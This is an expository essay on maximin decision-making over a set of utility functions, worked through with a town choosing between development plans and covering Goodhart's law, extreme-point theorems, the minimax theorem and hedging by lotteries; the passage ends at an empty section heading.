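# Why robust optimization over a set of utility functions is governed by the set's edges

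## Sets of utility functions, the maximin rule and Goodhart's law

Robust optimization is a family of methods for choosing when the right choice depends on something the chooser can bound but cannot estimate with confidence. Often this is a fact about the world, such as the load a bridge will carry. It can also be the standard of success, when an agent (a person, a committee or a computer program) has to act while nobody knows which way of scoring the results is right. One response is to collect every scoring method that seems admissible, find the lowest score each action receives from any of them, and take the action whose lowest score is highest. This is the maximin rule, which statisticians and economists have studied since the middle of the twentieth century. Its behavior depends on the shape of the set of scoring methods.

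### Options, lotteries and scores

An option is anything the agent can choose. Suppose a town has three plans before it, and that two features of each plan matter: yearly income, in millions, and extra visitors, in thousands. Plan A would bring 10 and 4, plan B would bring 8 and 1, and plan C, the status quo, brings 5 and 0. A utility function is a rule that gives every option a number, its score, with higher scores for better options. Nobody in the town disputes that income has weight 1. If extra visitors have weight t, an option x with income x₁ and extra visitors x₂ scores

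u_t(x) = x₁ + t·x₂.

| Option | Income | Extra visitors | Score at t = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4 | 12 |
| B | 8 | 1 | 8.5 |
| C | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The town's options also include tossing a coin between two plans. A gamble like this, with known probabilities, is called a lottery. Its score under a utility function is the average of its outcomes' scores, weighted by their probabilities, so an even toss between A and C scores half of 12 plus half of 5, which is 8.5. Moving ten percentage points of probability from C to A adds 0.7 to the score whatever the starting probabilities, so the score is linear in the probabilities.

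John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the classic reason for averaging in 1944. They assumed that a person can compare any two lotteries, that her preferences do not run in circles, and that small changes in the odds do not make her preferences jump. Their most important assumption was independence. If she prefers one lottery to another, she still prefers it after both are mixed with the same third lottery in the same proportion. Anyone who meets these conditions ranks lotteries by the average of some utility function.

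The linearity concerns probabilities only. A utility function can give the town less value for a second million than for the first, but an even chance of any prize still scores halfway between winning and losing it. The example uses a constant weight on income to keep the arithmetic easy. Multiplying all the scores by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, changes no preference, so the theorem leaves the scale and zero point open. This is harmless with a single utility function but matters with several, because the agent then compares numbers from different functions.

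### Why an agent might hold a set of utility functions

Perhaps the hardest of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions to believe is that a person can compare any two lotteries. For example, an even toss between plans A and C brings 7.5 of income and 2 of visitors on average, so it scores 7.5 + 2t, where t is the weight on visitors, while plan B scores 8 + t. Plan B is ahead by half a point at t = 0, and the toss is ahead by half a point at t = 1. A council that cannot decide between those two weights has no preference between B and the toss, but it does not find them equally good either. If B's income rose by 0.1, a council that had found them equally good would now choose B, while the undecided council would still have no preference.

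Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, extended the classic result to preferences that leave some pairs of lotteries unranked. If the other standard conditions hold, and the prizes meet a technical requirement that any finite list of prizes meets, a set of utility functions replaces the single one. One lottery is at least as good as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high under every function in the set. If the functions disagree about which lottery is better, the person does not rank the two lotteries.

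Two other situations also lead to a set of utility functions. In the first, several people have definite but different views. Hotel owners may give visitors a weight of 1, for example, while people who live above the bars give them a weight of −1. In the second, someone tries to learn a person's utility function from limited data, such as her choices. If she takes an option with features (4, 1) over one with (5, 0), the observer learns only that her t is at least 1, so a short record of choices leaves a range of weights possible. How much trust the set deserves depends on which situation produced it, but the mathematics is the same.

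In the town example, the weight t could lie anywhere between −a and b, where a and b are positive, and the central estimate is 0.5. The interval includes negative values because extra visitors may turn out to be a nuisance. The value set U is the set of utility functions that the agent treats as admissible. Here it contains every u_t with t in that interval.

Mixing two utility functions means averaging their scores in fixed proportions, so mixing u_0 and u_1 equally gives u_0.5. (A lottery mixes options instead of functions.) A set is convex when it contains every mixture of its members. The town's value set is convex because any average of two weights between −a and b also lies between them. An extreme point of a convex set is a member that is not a mixture of two other members. A triangle's extreme points are its three corners. The boundary, where membership stops, is usually larger. For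 example, the midpoint of a triangle's side is on the boundary but is not extreme, because it is a mixture of the two corners beside it. In a disc, every point of the rim is extreme. The town's value set is an interval, so its only extreme points are its two ends, the functions with t = −a and t = b, which are also its edges. This assumes that the set includes its boundary. The set of numbers strictly between 0 and 1 does not, and it has no extreme points.

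### The maximin rule

Ranking options only where all the functions in U give the same order is safe, but it often leaves the agent without a choice. The maximin rule fills the gap. Call the lowest score that an option receives from any function in the value set its robust value, and call a function that gives the chosen option this lowest score a binding function. The rule is to choose the option with the highest robust value:

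choose x to maximize min over u in U of u(x).

For the council that is undecided between weights of 0 and 1, plan B has a lowest score of 8 and the toss between A and C has a lowest score of 7.5. If those are the only two options, the maximin rule selects B.

Abraham Wald, a statistician at Columbia University, first outlined the idea in 1939, for losses instead of scores. Minimizing the largest loss is the same as maximizing the smallest score with the sign reversed. Wald wanted to know how to act on data whose source is only partly known. In one of his examples, an inspector tests a sample from a lot of manufactured goods and must accept or reject the lot without knowing what share of it is defective. Each procedure the inspector might follow has a risk, meaning an expected loss, for every possible share of defects. If he knew how often each share occurs, he could average the risks. Wald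 (1950), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, thought it reasonable in general to minimize the largest risk when such prior probabilities do not exist or the experimenter does not know them.

By then Wald had connected the rule to game theory, a step he dated to his work of 1945, the year he published *Statistical decision functions which minimize the maximum risk* (Wald 1945). The statistician plays against Nature, which picks the true state of affairs. Wald admitted that Nature can hardly be said to want the statistician to lose, but he thought it "perhaps not unreasonable" to act as if it did, since its choice is unknown. He also proved that under fairly weak conditions a minimax procedure is the best response to one particular set of prior probabilities, which he called least favorable. So someone who follows the rule and refuses to name any probabilities acts like someone who is sure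 of a pessimistic set of them. Sniedovich's tutorial *Wald's Mighty Maximin* describes how the rule has since spread through many disciplines.

Wald recommended the rule but did not say what preferences a person must have to follow it. *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986), a working paper that became a journal article in 1989, describes those preferences. It begins with a puzzle from Daniel Ellsberg. One urn holds 50 black and 50 red balls, and another holds 100 black and red balls in unknown proportions. A person wins $100 for guessing the color of a ball drawn from one of the urns. Many people do not care which color they bet on, but they prefer to bet on the urn with the known mix. No single probability for black in the unknown urn can account for this, because indifference between the colors would put it at one half, and then the two urns would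 be equally good.

A set of probabilities does account for it. Suppose the person considers every probability of black from 0.4 to 0.6 and judges each bet by its worst case, with utility measured in dollars. In the unknown urn, a bet on black is worth 40, because its worst case is a 0.4 probability of black. A bet on red is also worth 40, because its worst case is a 0.6 probability of black. A bet on either color in the known urn is worth 50.

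Gilboa and Schmeidler then identified the conditions on preferences that are equivalent to following this rule. They weakened independence, requiring it only for mixtures with an option whose result does not depend on the unknown facts. They also added uncertainty aversion, under which a mixture of two options a person finds equally good is at least as good as either. This allows her to prefer hedging, such as tossing a coin to pick her color in the unknown urn, which gives her an even chance of winning whatever the urn contains. Together with some standard conditions, these two conditions hold exactly when the person has one utility function and a closed, convex set of probabilities, and ranks options by their lowest expected utility over the set.

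In their theorem the set contains probabilities and there is one utility function. The town has the reverse problem, with known probabilities and many utility functions. For this case, Maccheroni (2002), in *Maxmin under risk*, gave the matching result, which states necessary and sufficient conditions for a person to rank lotteries by their lowest expected utility over a set of utility functions. He interprets this person as a conservative decision maker who is unsure how good the outcomes are and acts as if she considered many evaluations and took the worst. Cerreia-Vioglio (2009), in *Maxmin Expected Utility on a Subjective State Space*, interpreted a related class of preferences similarly, as pessimism and a lack of confidence in one's evaluations or future tastes. Much of the geometry is the same in both settings, because expected utility is linear in both the probabilities and the utility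 function.

These theorems justify less than one might hope, because they derive the set from a person's preferences. The set summarizes how she already chooses, so the question of whether it is the right set doesn't come up. For the town's council, somebody instead has to write down −a and b first, and the choice follows from them. A set specified in advance can be wrong, and an agent that optimizes against it may do badly as a result.

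### Goodhart's law

This kind of problem is usually called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975, writing about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The Arbital article *Goodhart's Curse* gives the example of IBM once paying its programmers by the line of code, which weakens any connection between the number of lines and useful work.

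Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, made the idea more exact. A regulator has a goal, cannot act on it directly, and selects for a proxy instead, that is, for some measurable stand-in. A Goodhart effect occurs when this optimization destroys the statistical relationship between the proxy and the goal. They distinguished four variants:

- Regressional: selecting for an imperfect proxy also selects for its noise, as when a basketball team drafts players by height alone.
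- Extremal: selection pushes into a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds, as when the wind exceeds what a gauge can measure.
- Causal: the regulator's own intervention breaks the link, as when a teacher raises grades by changing them on paper.
- Adversarial: another agent with different goals exploits the proxy, as in the story of the bounty on cobras in colonial India, which led people to breed them.

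The basketball example comes from *Embedded Agency* (2019), which compares the regressional and extremal variants to interpolation and extrapolation. The extremal variant is harder to anticipate because it involves a sharp change in behavior.

The harm from optimizing a proxy depends partly on how its errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyzes a simple model in which the proxy equals the goal plus an error. The effect is weak when the errors follow a normal distribution, where very large values are extremely rare. When the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's distribution, proxy and goal are negatively correlated among the options with the top proxy scores, so pushing the proxy higher there tends to lower the goal.

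Using a set of utility functions avoids relying on a single proxy, but the set can also be wrong. Arbital argues this informally for a similar case, an artificial agent that has a probability distribution over utility functions and avoids options that might be bad under some of them. Somebody has to define the agent's uncertainty, and a strong optimizer will tend to find the options for which that definition is mistaken. The article concedes that nobody has yet convincingly written out the exact conditions under which this problem arises, but the argument still applies to the town. When the council replaced a single doubtful number, 0.5, with an interval for t, it added two more numbers that it could get wrong, −a and b. An error in any of the three matters only if the choice among A, B, C and their lotteries depends on it.

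## Why the worst score occurs at an extreme point of the set

The maximin rule involves two nested searches. For each option, the inner search finds the function in the value set that gives it the lowest score. The outer search then picks the option whose lowest score is highest. The inner search is simple because it only has to check the extreme points.

Plan A in the town example scores 10 + 4t, where the weight t on visitors can lie anywhere from −a to b. The score is a straight line that rises with t, so it is lowest at t = −a. If the line fell as t increased, it would be lowest at t = b. A straight line can't dip in the middle, so even when it is flat, no point is lower than both ends.

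The line is straight because mixing two utility functions means averaging their scores. If u is a mixture of v and w in shares λ and 1 − λ, then for every option x

u(x) = λ·v(x) + (1 − λ)·w(x).

The score of a fixed option is linear in the utility function. This is different from being linear in the probabilities of a lottery.

### A proof for polygons

With two uncertain weights, the value set is a region of the plane instead of an interval. Suppose plan A also puts three large illuminated signs on the seafront, while B and C put up none. The council cannot tell whether visitors and residents will find the signs charming or ugly, so the weight s on each sign may be positive or negative. Plan A now scores 10 + 4t + 3s, and each utility function corresponds to a point (t, s). If t ranges from −0.5 to 1.5 and s from −0.5 to 0.5, the value set is a rectangle whose extreme points are its four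 corners.

An option's lowest score over a convex polygon occurs at a corner. Take any point P that is not a corner, and draw a line from a corner through P to the point Q where it leaves the polygon. Q is a mixture of the two corners at the ends of the side it lies on, and P is a mixture of Q and the corner where the line began, so P is a mixture of at most three corners. By linearity, the option's score at P is the same mixture of its scores at those corners. An average cannot be smaller than its smallest term, so the option's score at one or more of those corners is no higher than its score at P.

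At the four corners of the rectangle, plan A scores 6.5, 9.5, 14.5 and 17.5. Its robust value is the lowest of these, 6.5, and checking the points inside is unnecessary. The center, for example, gives 12, the average of the four.

A box with 20 uncertain weights has more than a million corners, but we can find the worst one without checking them all. We set each weight to its low end if the option has a positive amount of that feature and to its high end if the amount is negative.

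### The general theorem

The polygon argument works because every point is a mixture of corners. Hermann Minkowski proved that the same holds for closed and bounded convex sets in three dimensions, with extreme points in place of corners, and Ernst Steinitz extended the result to any finite number of dimensions. This covers a council with a finite list of doubtful weights. It does not cover one that is unsure of the whole curve relating income to its value, since a curve can vary in infinitely many ways. For such cases there is the Krein–Milman theorem, which Mark Krein and David Milman published in 1940 in a slightly less general form than the modern one. A compact convex set is the smallest closed convex set that contains its extreme points, so each of its members is a mixture of extreme points or a limit of such mixtures. (In finitely many dimensions, compact means closed and bounded.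 In infinitely many it is a stronger requirement.)

Heinz Bauer proved this result for optimization in 1958. As Bachir (2018) states it in *Extension Of The Bauer's Maximum Principle For Compact Metrizable Sets*, a convex function that satisfies a mild continuity requirement reaches its maximum over a non-empty, compact, convex set at some extreme point of that set. The set must lie in a Hausdorff locally convex space, a technical condition that ordinary finite-dimensional space meets. The maximin rule uses a minimum, but the result still applies because a linear score remains linear, and so convex, when its sign is reversed. *Functional Inequalities on Weighted Riemannian Manifolds Subject to Curvature-Dimension Conditions* (2019) states directly that the minimum of a continuous linear function over the set equals its minimum over the extreme points.

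Fix an option x, let m be its lowest score over U, and let F be the set of functions in U that give it exactly m. F is compact and convex, so by the Krein–Milman theorem it has an extreme point e. Suppose e were a mixture of two other members of U. Their scores for x would average to m, and neither could be below m, so both would equal m. Both functions would then belong to F, which contradicts e being an extreme point of F. Hence e is an extreme point of U that gives x its lowest score.

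The theorem guarantees that at least one minimum occurs at an extreme point, but there may be others. *Optimal Large-Contest Design* (2026) states as part of the principle that the optimizers form a face of the set. For a linear score on a polygon, that means a corner, a whole side or the entire polygon. Plan C brings no visitors and no signs, so it scores 5 under every function in the value set. Bachir shows that, on compact sets where one can measure distances, an arbitrarily small change to the function being optimized can break such a tie and leave a single optimum, which is then an extreme point. If plan C brought ten extra visitors, its score in the original example would be 5 + 0.01t, and t = −a would be the only weight that gives the lowest value.

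Without the conditions on the set, a worst score may not exist. If the council admits every weight above −a but excludes −a itself, plan A's score can get arbitrarily close to 10 − 4a but never reach it. This does little harm, because the council can use the limit as the robust value. If t has no lower limit, the scores of A and B can fall indefinitely, and the council chooses C whatever the other plans offer.

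### Mixtures and additions

A mixture of utility functions in the set gives each option a score between those of the functions it mixes, so including the mixture never lowers an option's robust value. The council could delete the central weight of 0.5 and every other weight strictly between −a and b from its value set without changing any plan's robust value.

Adding every mixture of the functions on a list also leaves every robust value unchanged. *Solution of Robust Linear Optimization Problems* (2025) gives the general result that a robust problem stays the same when its uncertainty set is replaced by its closed convex hull, the smallest closed convex set that contains it. The value set therefore doesn't have to be convex. If the hotel owners insist on a weight of 1 and the people above the bars on −1, the maximin choice for those two functions is also the maximin choice for the whole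 interval between them, so it doesn't matter whether the council regards a compromise weight of 0.2 as admissible.

Because the worst score occurs at an extreme point, the inner search only has to check the set's corners when there are finitely many of them. *An Experimental Comparison of Uncertainty Sets for Robust Shortest Path Problems* (2017) uses one constraint per cost scenario to find routes through a network with uncertain travel costs. The result is the same as for the convex hull of the scenarios. The outer search can still be hard. Finding the route with the lowest worst-case cost is NP-hard even with only two scenarios, so no known method solves every large case quickly.

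Adding a function that is not a mixture of the others can lower robust values but can never raise them, because the minimum of a longer list is never higher than the minimum of a shorter one. Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis (2010) say in *Theory and applications of Robust Optimization* that, as a rough rule, the bigger the set, the lower the best value the robust problem can reach. Whether an addition matters depends on the options. Raising b from 1 to 2 adds new functions to the town's set, none of them a mixture of the old ones, but no robust value falls, because A and B score higher at larger weights and C's score never changes. Lowering −a from −0.5 to −1 reduces A's robust value from 8 to 6 and B's from 7.5 to 7, which reverses their order.

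The minimum also does not depend on how many people hold a view or how likely it is to be right. If a thousand residents favor a weight of 0.5 and one favors −1, the robust values are the same as if one favored 0.5 and a thousand favored −1.

### The town's choice

In the original example, without the signs, each plan's lowest score occurs at t = −a:

| Plan | Score at weight t | Robust value | a = 0.5 | a = 1 | a = 4 |
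|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 + 4t | 10 − 4a | 8 | 6 | −6 |
| B | 8 + t | 8 − a | 7.5 | 7 | 4 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A has a higher robust value than B when 10 − 4a > 8 − a, that is, when a < 2/3. B has a higher robust value than C when 8 − a > 5, that is, when a < 3. So the maximin choice is A for a below 2/3, B for a between 2/3 and 3, and C for a above 3, with two plans tied at each threshold.

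The council could raise b from 1 to 100, or move its best guess from 0.5 to 0.9, without changing its choice, as long as −a stayed the same. It chooses as if it were certain that the weight is −a, much as Wald's minimax statistician acts as if the least favorable probabilities were true. Choosing between the plans at random doesn't help here, because one utility function gives all three their lowest scores, although randomizing can raise the worst case in other problems. The value of b would matter if some plan reduced the number of visitors.

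If the council describes its interval as a central estimate of 0.5 plus or minus r, then −a = 0.5 − r, and the robust values become 12 − 4r for A, 8.5 − r for B and 5 for C. Each value is the plan's central score minus r times its number of extra visitors. The central estimate appears in the formula again only because moving it now moves both ends of the interval.

The thresholds are easier to explain when the robust value is written as a central score minus a penalty. Moving from A to B lowers the central score by 3.5 points and exposure to the doubtful weight by 3 units, so it raises the robust value once r exceeds 3.5/3, or about 1.17. Moving from B to C lowers the central score by another 3.5 points and exposure by one unit, so it raises the robust value once r exceeds 3.5. These are the same thresholds as before, since a = r − 0.5. Chassein and Goerigk (2016), in *Variable-Sized Uncertainty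 and Inverse Problems in Robust Optimization*, prove a general result of this kind for problems with yes-or-no decisions and uncertain costs. As the set grows around a fixed center, the best option runs through a finite list, and each entry is best over one range of sizes.

Chassein and Goerigk show that if each cost can deviate in proportion to its central value, the option that is best at the center stays best however large the set becomes. Something similar would happen in the town if every weight, including the one on income, could be wrong by up to the same percentage. At 30 percent, each plan's worst score would be 70 percent of its central score, and A would remain ahead. So the council can learn little from the size of a set without also knowing in which directions it extends.

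### Round sets

A rectangle allows both doubtful weights to take their worst values together, which may seem too pessimistic. One alternative is a disc. In the version with the signs, let the value set contain every pair (t, s) within a distance r of the central pair (0.5, 0). Plan A scores 12 at the center, and its score changes by 4d₁ + 3d₂ if the weights move by (d₁, d₂). For a move of a given length, the score falls most when the move points directly away from (4, 3). Since (4, 3) has length 5, the score then falls by 5 times the length of the move. The worst move has length r, so the robust value of A is 12 − 5r. For B, which brings one unit of visitors and no signs, it is 8.5 − r.

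If the council is surer of one weight than of the other, the disc becomes an ellipse. In any number of dimensions the set is an ellipsoid around a central function u₀, and the robust value has the form

u₀(x) − r·√(xᵀQx).

In the square root, x is how much of each doubtful feature the option has, and the matrix Q describes how far the ellipsoid extends in each direction and how it tilts. The root measures the option's exposure to the uncertain directions. Bertsimas and colleagues give the corresponding formula for constraints, which they credit to Aharon Ben-Tal and Arkadi Nemirovski. They also report that norms other than ordinary distance lead to similar penalties.

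Suppose r = 1 and the weight on signs can deviate only half as far as the weight on visitors. A's penalty is then √(4² + 1.5²), or about 4.27, and its robust value of 7.73 is higher than B's 7.5. With the full disc, A's robust value is 7, so B is better.

The shape of the set matters even when its width along each axis stays the same. The table compares three sets around (0.5, 0) in which either weight can deviate by 1 if the other stays put:

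| Permitted deviations | Penalty for A | Robust value of A | Robust value of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each weight by up to 1 (square) | 4 + 3 = 7 | 5 | 7.5 |
| Total distance up to 1 (disc) | 5 | 7 | 7.5 |
| Sum of the two deviations up to 1 (diamond) | 4 | 8 | 7.5 |

The maximin choice is B for the square and the disc, and A for the diamond. The three sets differ only in how far they extend toward combinations in which both weights are off, and only A is affected by errors in both. The diamond is a simple case of what Bertsimas and colleagues call a budget of uncertainty, a limit on how much can go wrong in total.

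The square and the diamond have four extreme points each, but every point on the rim of a disc is extreme, so no finite list of functions can replace the disc. For a square, any plan that adds both visitors and signs has the same worst corner, whatever the proportions. For the disc with r = 1, plan A's worst function has weights (−0.3, −0.6) and plan B's has (−0.5, 0). Adding a fourth sign to plan A would move its worst function to about (−0.21, −0.71), and removing all its signs would move it to the same point as B's. Each point on the rim is the worst one for some possible plan, so changing a plan can also change which function determines its robust value.

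## When the edges fix the choice and when a hedge removes their influence

When the council had only plans A, B and C, each plan scored lowest at the lower end of the interval, t = −a, so that end determined the council's choice. Suppose someone now proposes plan D, which converts a seafront hotel into offices. It would bring 9 of income and 3 thousand fewer visitors, so its features are (9, −3) and its score is 9 − 3t. Plan D scores lowest at the upper end, t = b, where A and B score highest.

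The scores of A and D move in opposite directions as t changes, so the council can combine the two options to cancel t. A lottery that selects A with probability 3/7 and D with probability 4/7 brings an average of (3·4 − 4·3)/7 = 0 extra visitors and (3·10 + 4·9)/7 = 66/7 of income, so it scores 66/7, or about 9.43, for every value of t. An option with the same score under every function in the value set is a complete hedge. Changing a or b does not affect this lottery's score.

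### Options and utility functions

The set of options and the set of utility functions both have extreme points. By Bauer's principle, an option's worst score occurs at an extreme point of the set of utility functions, but the principle does not imply that the option the rule chooses is an extreme point of the set of options.

Each plan is a point on a graph with income on one axis and visitors on the other. The lotteries over A, C and D fill a triangle, and B lies inside it. Under a single utility function, the score is linear across the triangle, so no lottery can beat the best corner. The robust value is the lowest of several linear scores, so a lottery can beat every corner. Suppose a = b = 1, and let p be the probability of A in a lottery between A and D. The lottery scores 12 − 6p at t = −1 and 6 + 8p at t = 1. As p goes from 0 to 1, the lower of these scores rises from 6 to 66/7 at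 p = 3/7, then falls back to 6. The best point is partway along a side of the triangle.

The chosen option can also lie strictly inside the set of options, so maximin does not generally push choices to the boundary. If the council ignored income and the weight t on visitors could be anything from −1 to 1, A would score 4t and D would score −3t. Their lotteries would cover every average from 3 thousand fewer visitors to 4 thousand more, and maximin would choose an average change of zero, which is inside that range. In the actual example, the chosen lottery is on the triangle's boundary only because every function in the value set favors income and the council could get more income by moving from any point inside the triangle.

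### The choice as a linear program

A linear program maximizes a linear expression subject to linear equations and inequalities. The maximin rule takes this form when the council has a finite list of plans and the value set has finitely many extreme points. With a = b = 1, the council looks for probabilities p_A, p_B, p_C and p_D, and for the largest guaranteed score z, such that

6p_A + 7p_B + 5p_C + 12p_D ≥ z (the scores at t = −1),

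14p_A + 9p_B + 5p_C + 6p_D ≥ z (the scores at t = 1).

The probabilities must be nonnegative and sum to 1. Weights between −1 and 1 need no separate inequalities. The solution is the lottery above, with z = 66/7.

A box with 20 doubtful weights has more than a million corners, so writing one inequality per corner is impractical. Wei (2020), in *Tutorials on Advanced Optimization Methods*, notes that one can describe a polyhedron by its corners or by the inequalities that bound it, and that converting between the two gets harder as the dimension grows. For a box, writing the robust value as a central score minus a penalty avoids the corners. Each doubtful feature adds to the penalty the largest possible deviation of its weight times the absolute amount of the feature. The program can replace each absolute amount with a new variable that must be at least the amount and at least its negative,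 which takes 20 extra variables and 40 short inequalities instead of more than a million inequalities.

### The minimax theorem

Let V(u) be the best score that any option attains under the utility function u. In the town, V(t) is the highest of 10 + 4t, 8 + t, 5 and 9 − 3t. For any option x and any function u in the value set, the robust value of x is at most u(x), which is at most V(u). So no option can guarantee more than the smallest value of V. The minimax theorem states that some option guarantees exactly that much:

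max over x of min over u of u(x) = min over u of V(u).

John von Neumann proved this in 1928 for games in which two players choose probabilities over finite lists of moves. Maurice Sion extended it in 1958 to a much larger class of sets and scores. The theorem applies here because the set of lotteries over a finite list of plans and the value set are both compact and convex, and scores are linear in the lottery and in the function.

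V is convex, meaning that its value at a mixture of two utility functions is at most the same mixture of its values at those two functions. This is because an agent facing the mixture must pick one option for both functions, but can pick a different option for each when it faces them separately. Unlike a fixed option's score, V can have its only lowest point in the middle of the set.

For a single doubtful weight, the shape of V is enough to prove the theorem. Suppose V is lowest at a point strictly inside the interval. V does not fall in either direction from there, so the plans that are best at that point include one whose score never falls as t increases and one whose score never rises. Some lottery between the two has a score that does not depend on t. Both plans score the minimum of V at the lowest point, so the lottery scores that minimum everywhere. If V is lowest at the left end,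 some plan that is best there has a score that never falls as t increases, so its worst score is at the left end and equals the minimum of V. The same argument works at the right end, with a plan whose score never rises.

The first case requires the lottery. According to *Statistical minimax theorems via nonstandard analysis* (2022), the minimax theorem for statistical decisions with finitely many possible states of the world fails without randomized procedures. In the town with a = b = 1, D by itself has a robust value of 6, so a council that refuses to randomize still chooses B, which has a robust value of 7. The minimum of V is 66/7, so refusing to randomize lowers the guaranteed score by 17/7, or about 2.43 points. The equality can also fail when there are infinitely many states, according to the same paper. The town's interval contains infinitely many weights, but the equality still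 holds there because the two ends determine every robust value.

### Boundary or complete hedge

A function in the value set is least favorable if V is lowest there. Let u* be least favorable and let x* be a maximin option. The score u*(x*) is at least the robust value of x* and at most V(u*). The minimax theorem implies that these two bounds are equal, so u* gives x* its lowest score. Every least favorable function is therefore a binding function.

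Suppose that u* is not on the boundary of the value set. Then for any other function v in the set, the line from v through u* continues a little way beyond u* to another member, w. So u* is a mixture of v and w, and the score of x* under u* is the same mixture of its scores under v and w. Neither of those scores can be below u*(x*), the lowest score that any function in the set gives x*, so both must equal it. Since v could be any function in the set, every function in the set gives x* the same score.

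The result is that either every least favorable function lies on the boundary of the value set, or the chosen option is a complete hedge. Both can be true of the same choice. Without plan D, the council chooses C when a is more than 3. C scores 5 for every t, so it is a complete hedge, and V is lowest for all weights from −a up to −3, including the end of the interval. (The boundary here is relative to the set. The town's interval is a line segment, so its boundary consists of its two ends even if someone draws it in a plane.)

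Conversely, a complete hedge is a maximin option if it is also the best option under at least one function in the set. No rival scores more than the hedge under that function, so no rival has a higher worst score. The lottery between A and D meets this condition at t = −1/7, where A and D both score 66/7 and the other plans score less. C is also a complete hedge, but it does not meet the condition because it is not best under any weight when D is available.

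Statisticians use the same test to find minimax procedures. *On the Bayesness, minimaxity, and admissibility of point estimators of allelic frequencies* (2015) applies it to estimating how common a variant of a gene is in a population. The paper derives the best estimator for each of a family of prior distributions, then finds the prior whose estimator has the same expected squared error whatever the true frequency is. That estimator is minimax and its prior is least favorable. With a sample of 50 people, the paper's formula gives an expected squared error of 1/484, or a typical error of about 4.5 percentage points.

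Randomizing is not always necessary. *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory* (Grünwald and Dawid, 2004) analyzes a game in which a forecaster announces probabilities and incurs a penalty equal to the logarithm of one over the probability announced for the actual outcome. The forecaster knows only that the true distribution belongs to some convex set. Suppose a quantity can be 0, 1 or 2 and its average is known to be 1. The outcomes 0 and 2 must then have equal probabilities of at most 1/2. A forecaster who announces one third for each outcome expects a penalty of about 1.58, using logarithms to base 2, whatever the true distribution is.

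Because the forecaster minimizes a penalty instead of maximizing a utility, the least favorable distribution is the one whose lowest attainable penalty is highest. That lowest penalty is 0 if the outcome is certain to be 1, and 1 if the outcome is 0 or 2 with equal chances. It peaks between these two cases, at 1.58, when all three outcomes are equally likely. So the least favorable distribution lies between the set's edges, and the best forecast is a complete hedge, which Grünwald and Dawid call an equalizer rule. They show that, under mild conditions, such forecasts arise generally when the forecaster knows only an average.

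### The two cases in the town

Without D, V never falls as t increases, so t = −a is always least favorable. With D, V falls until t = −1/7 and then rises. If a is less than 1/7, the interval includes only the rising part, so t = −a is still least favorable and the council chooses A. Once a exceeds 1/7, t = −1/7 is least favorable, however large a is. The table shows the choice and its robust value for b = 1.

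| a | Only A, B and C | With D, no randomizing | With D and lotteries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | A, 9.6 | A, 9.6 | A, 9.6 |
| 1 | B, 7 | B, 7 | 3/7 A and 4/7 D, 9.43 |
| 4 | C, 5 | D, 6 | 3/7 A and 4/7 D, 9.43 |

If the council doesn't randomize, both edges can affect its choice. At a = 1 it selects B, but if b were 0.5 instead of 1, D's worst score would rise from 6 to 7.5 and the council would select D. With lotteries, neither edge affects the choice as long as −1/7 stays inside the interval. Even if the council allowed every weight, the lottery would still guarantee 66/7.

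The guarantee has a price. At the council's central estimate of t = 0.5, A scores 12 and the lottery scores 9.43.

When −a was least favorable and the council chose A or B, it acted like someone certain that the weight is −a. In the interior case, however, someone certain that t = −1/7 would be indifferent between A, D and every lottery between them, and would have no reason to choose the probabilities 3/7 and 4/7. The council chooses them to do well at the other weights too. Every weight in the interval is binding because the hedge scores 66/7 under each, but only −1/7 is least favorable.

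### What the hedge relies on

The guarantee applies to the lottery before the draw. Afterwards the town has either A or D, and its score depends on t again. If the draw selects A and the true weight is −1, the score is 6, lower than the 7 that B would have given.

Whether this matters depends on what the value set represents. If there is one correct weight that nobody knows, the draw gives the council no information about it, and the expected score is 66/7 at every weight. But suppose the weight can respond to the draw, for instance because an opponent of the winning plan gets to frame the evaluation. Then A and D would each receive their worst score of 6, so the lottery would be worth only 6, and B would be better. Someone who thinks the council should be able to defend whichever plan it ends up with will prefer B for a similar reason. The minimax theorem does not settle this disagreement,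 because it assumes that the worst function is the worst for the lottery as a whole.

The hedge also relies on accurate estimates of the plans. If D would reduce visitors by 2 thousand instead of 3 thousand, the lottery would bring 4/7 of a thousand extra visitors on average and would score 66/7 + (4/7)t. At t = −1 that is 8.86, still above B's 7, but at t = −100 it is about −48. So a council that admits extreme weights because it trusts the hedge risks a large loss if the 4 or the −3 is slightly wrong. A small error in these estimates gives the edges their influence back, and the error does more damage the farther out the edges are.

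### Partial hedges

With several doubtful weights, an option can be hedged against some and exposed to others. Suppose plan A has its three illuminated signs again and the other plans have none. Let t range from −0.5 to 1.5 and the weight s on each sign from −0.5 to 0.5. The lottery between A and D now includes 9/7 of a sign on average, so it scores 66/7 + (9/7)s. Its worst score is 123/14 (about 8.79), which occurs along the whole side of the rectangle where s = −0.5.

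The lottery is still the maximin choice. The least favorable function has t = 1/14 and s = −0.5, so it lies between the corners of the side s = −0.5. The proof above also shows that if a least favorable function lies strictly inside a side of the polygon, the chosen option has the same score under every function on that side. Here the limits on t don't affect the choice or its robust value, but the lower limit on s does. Lowering it from −0.5 to −0.6 reduces the guaranteed score by about 0.13.

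At a lower limit of −1, the signs make the lottery between A and D too risky, since it would guarantee only 8.14. Choosing B with probability 3/4 and D with probability 1/4 brings no visitors and no signs on average and scores 8.25 under every function, so the council switches to it. The switch happens once the lower limit falls below −11/12, and lowering the limit further makes no difference.

A disc has no sides, so the intermediate case disappears. Either a single point on the rim determines the chosen option's worst score, or the option is a complete hedge. With the disc of radius 1 around (0.5, 0), the council chooses the same lottery between B and D, because B and D tie for best under some functions in the disc's interior.

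### How much each function matters

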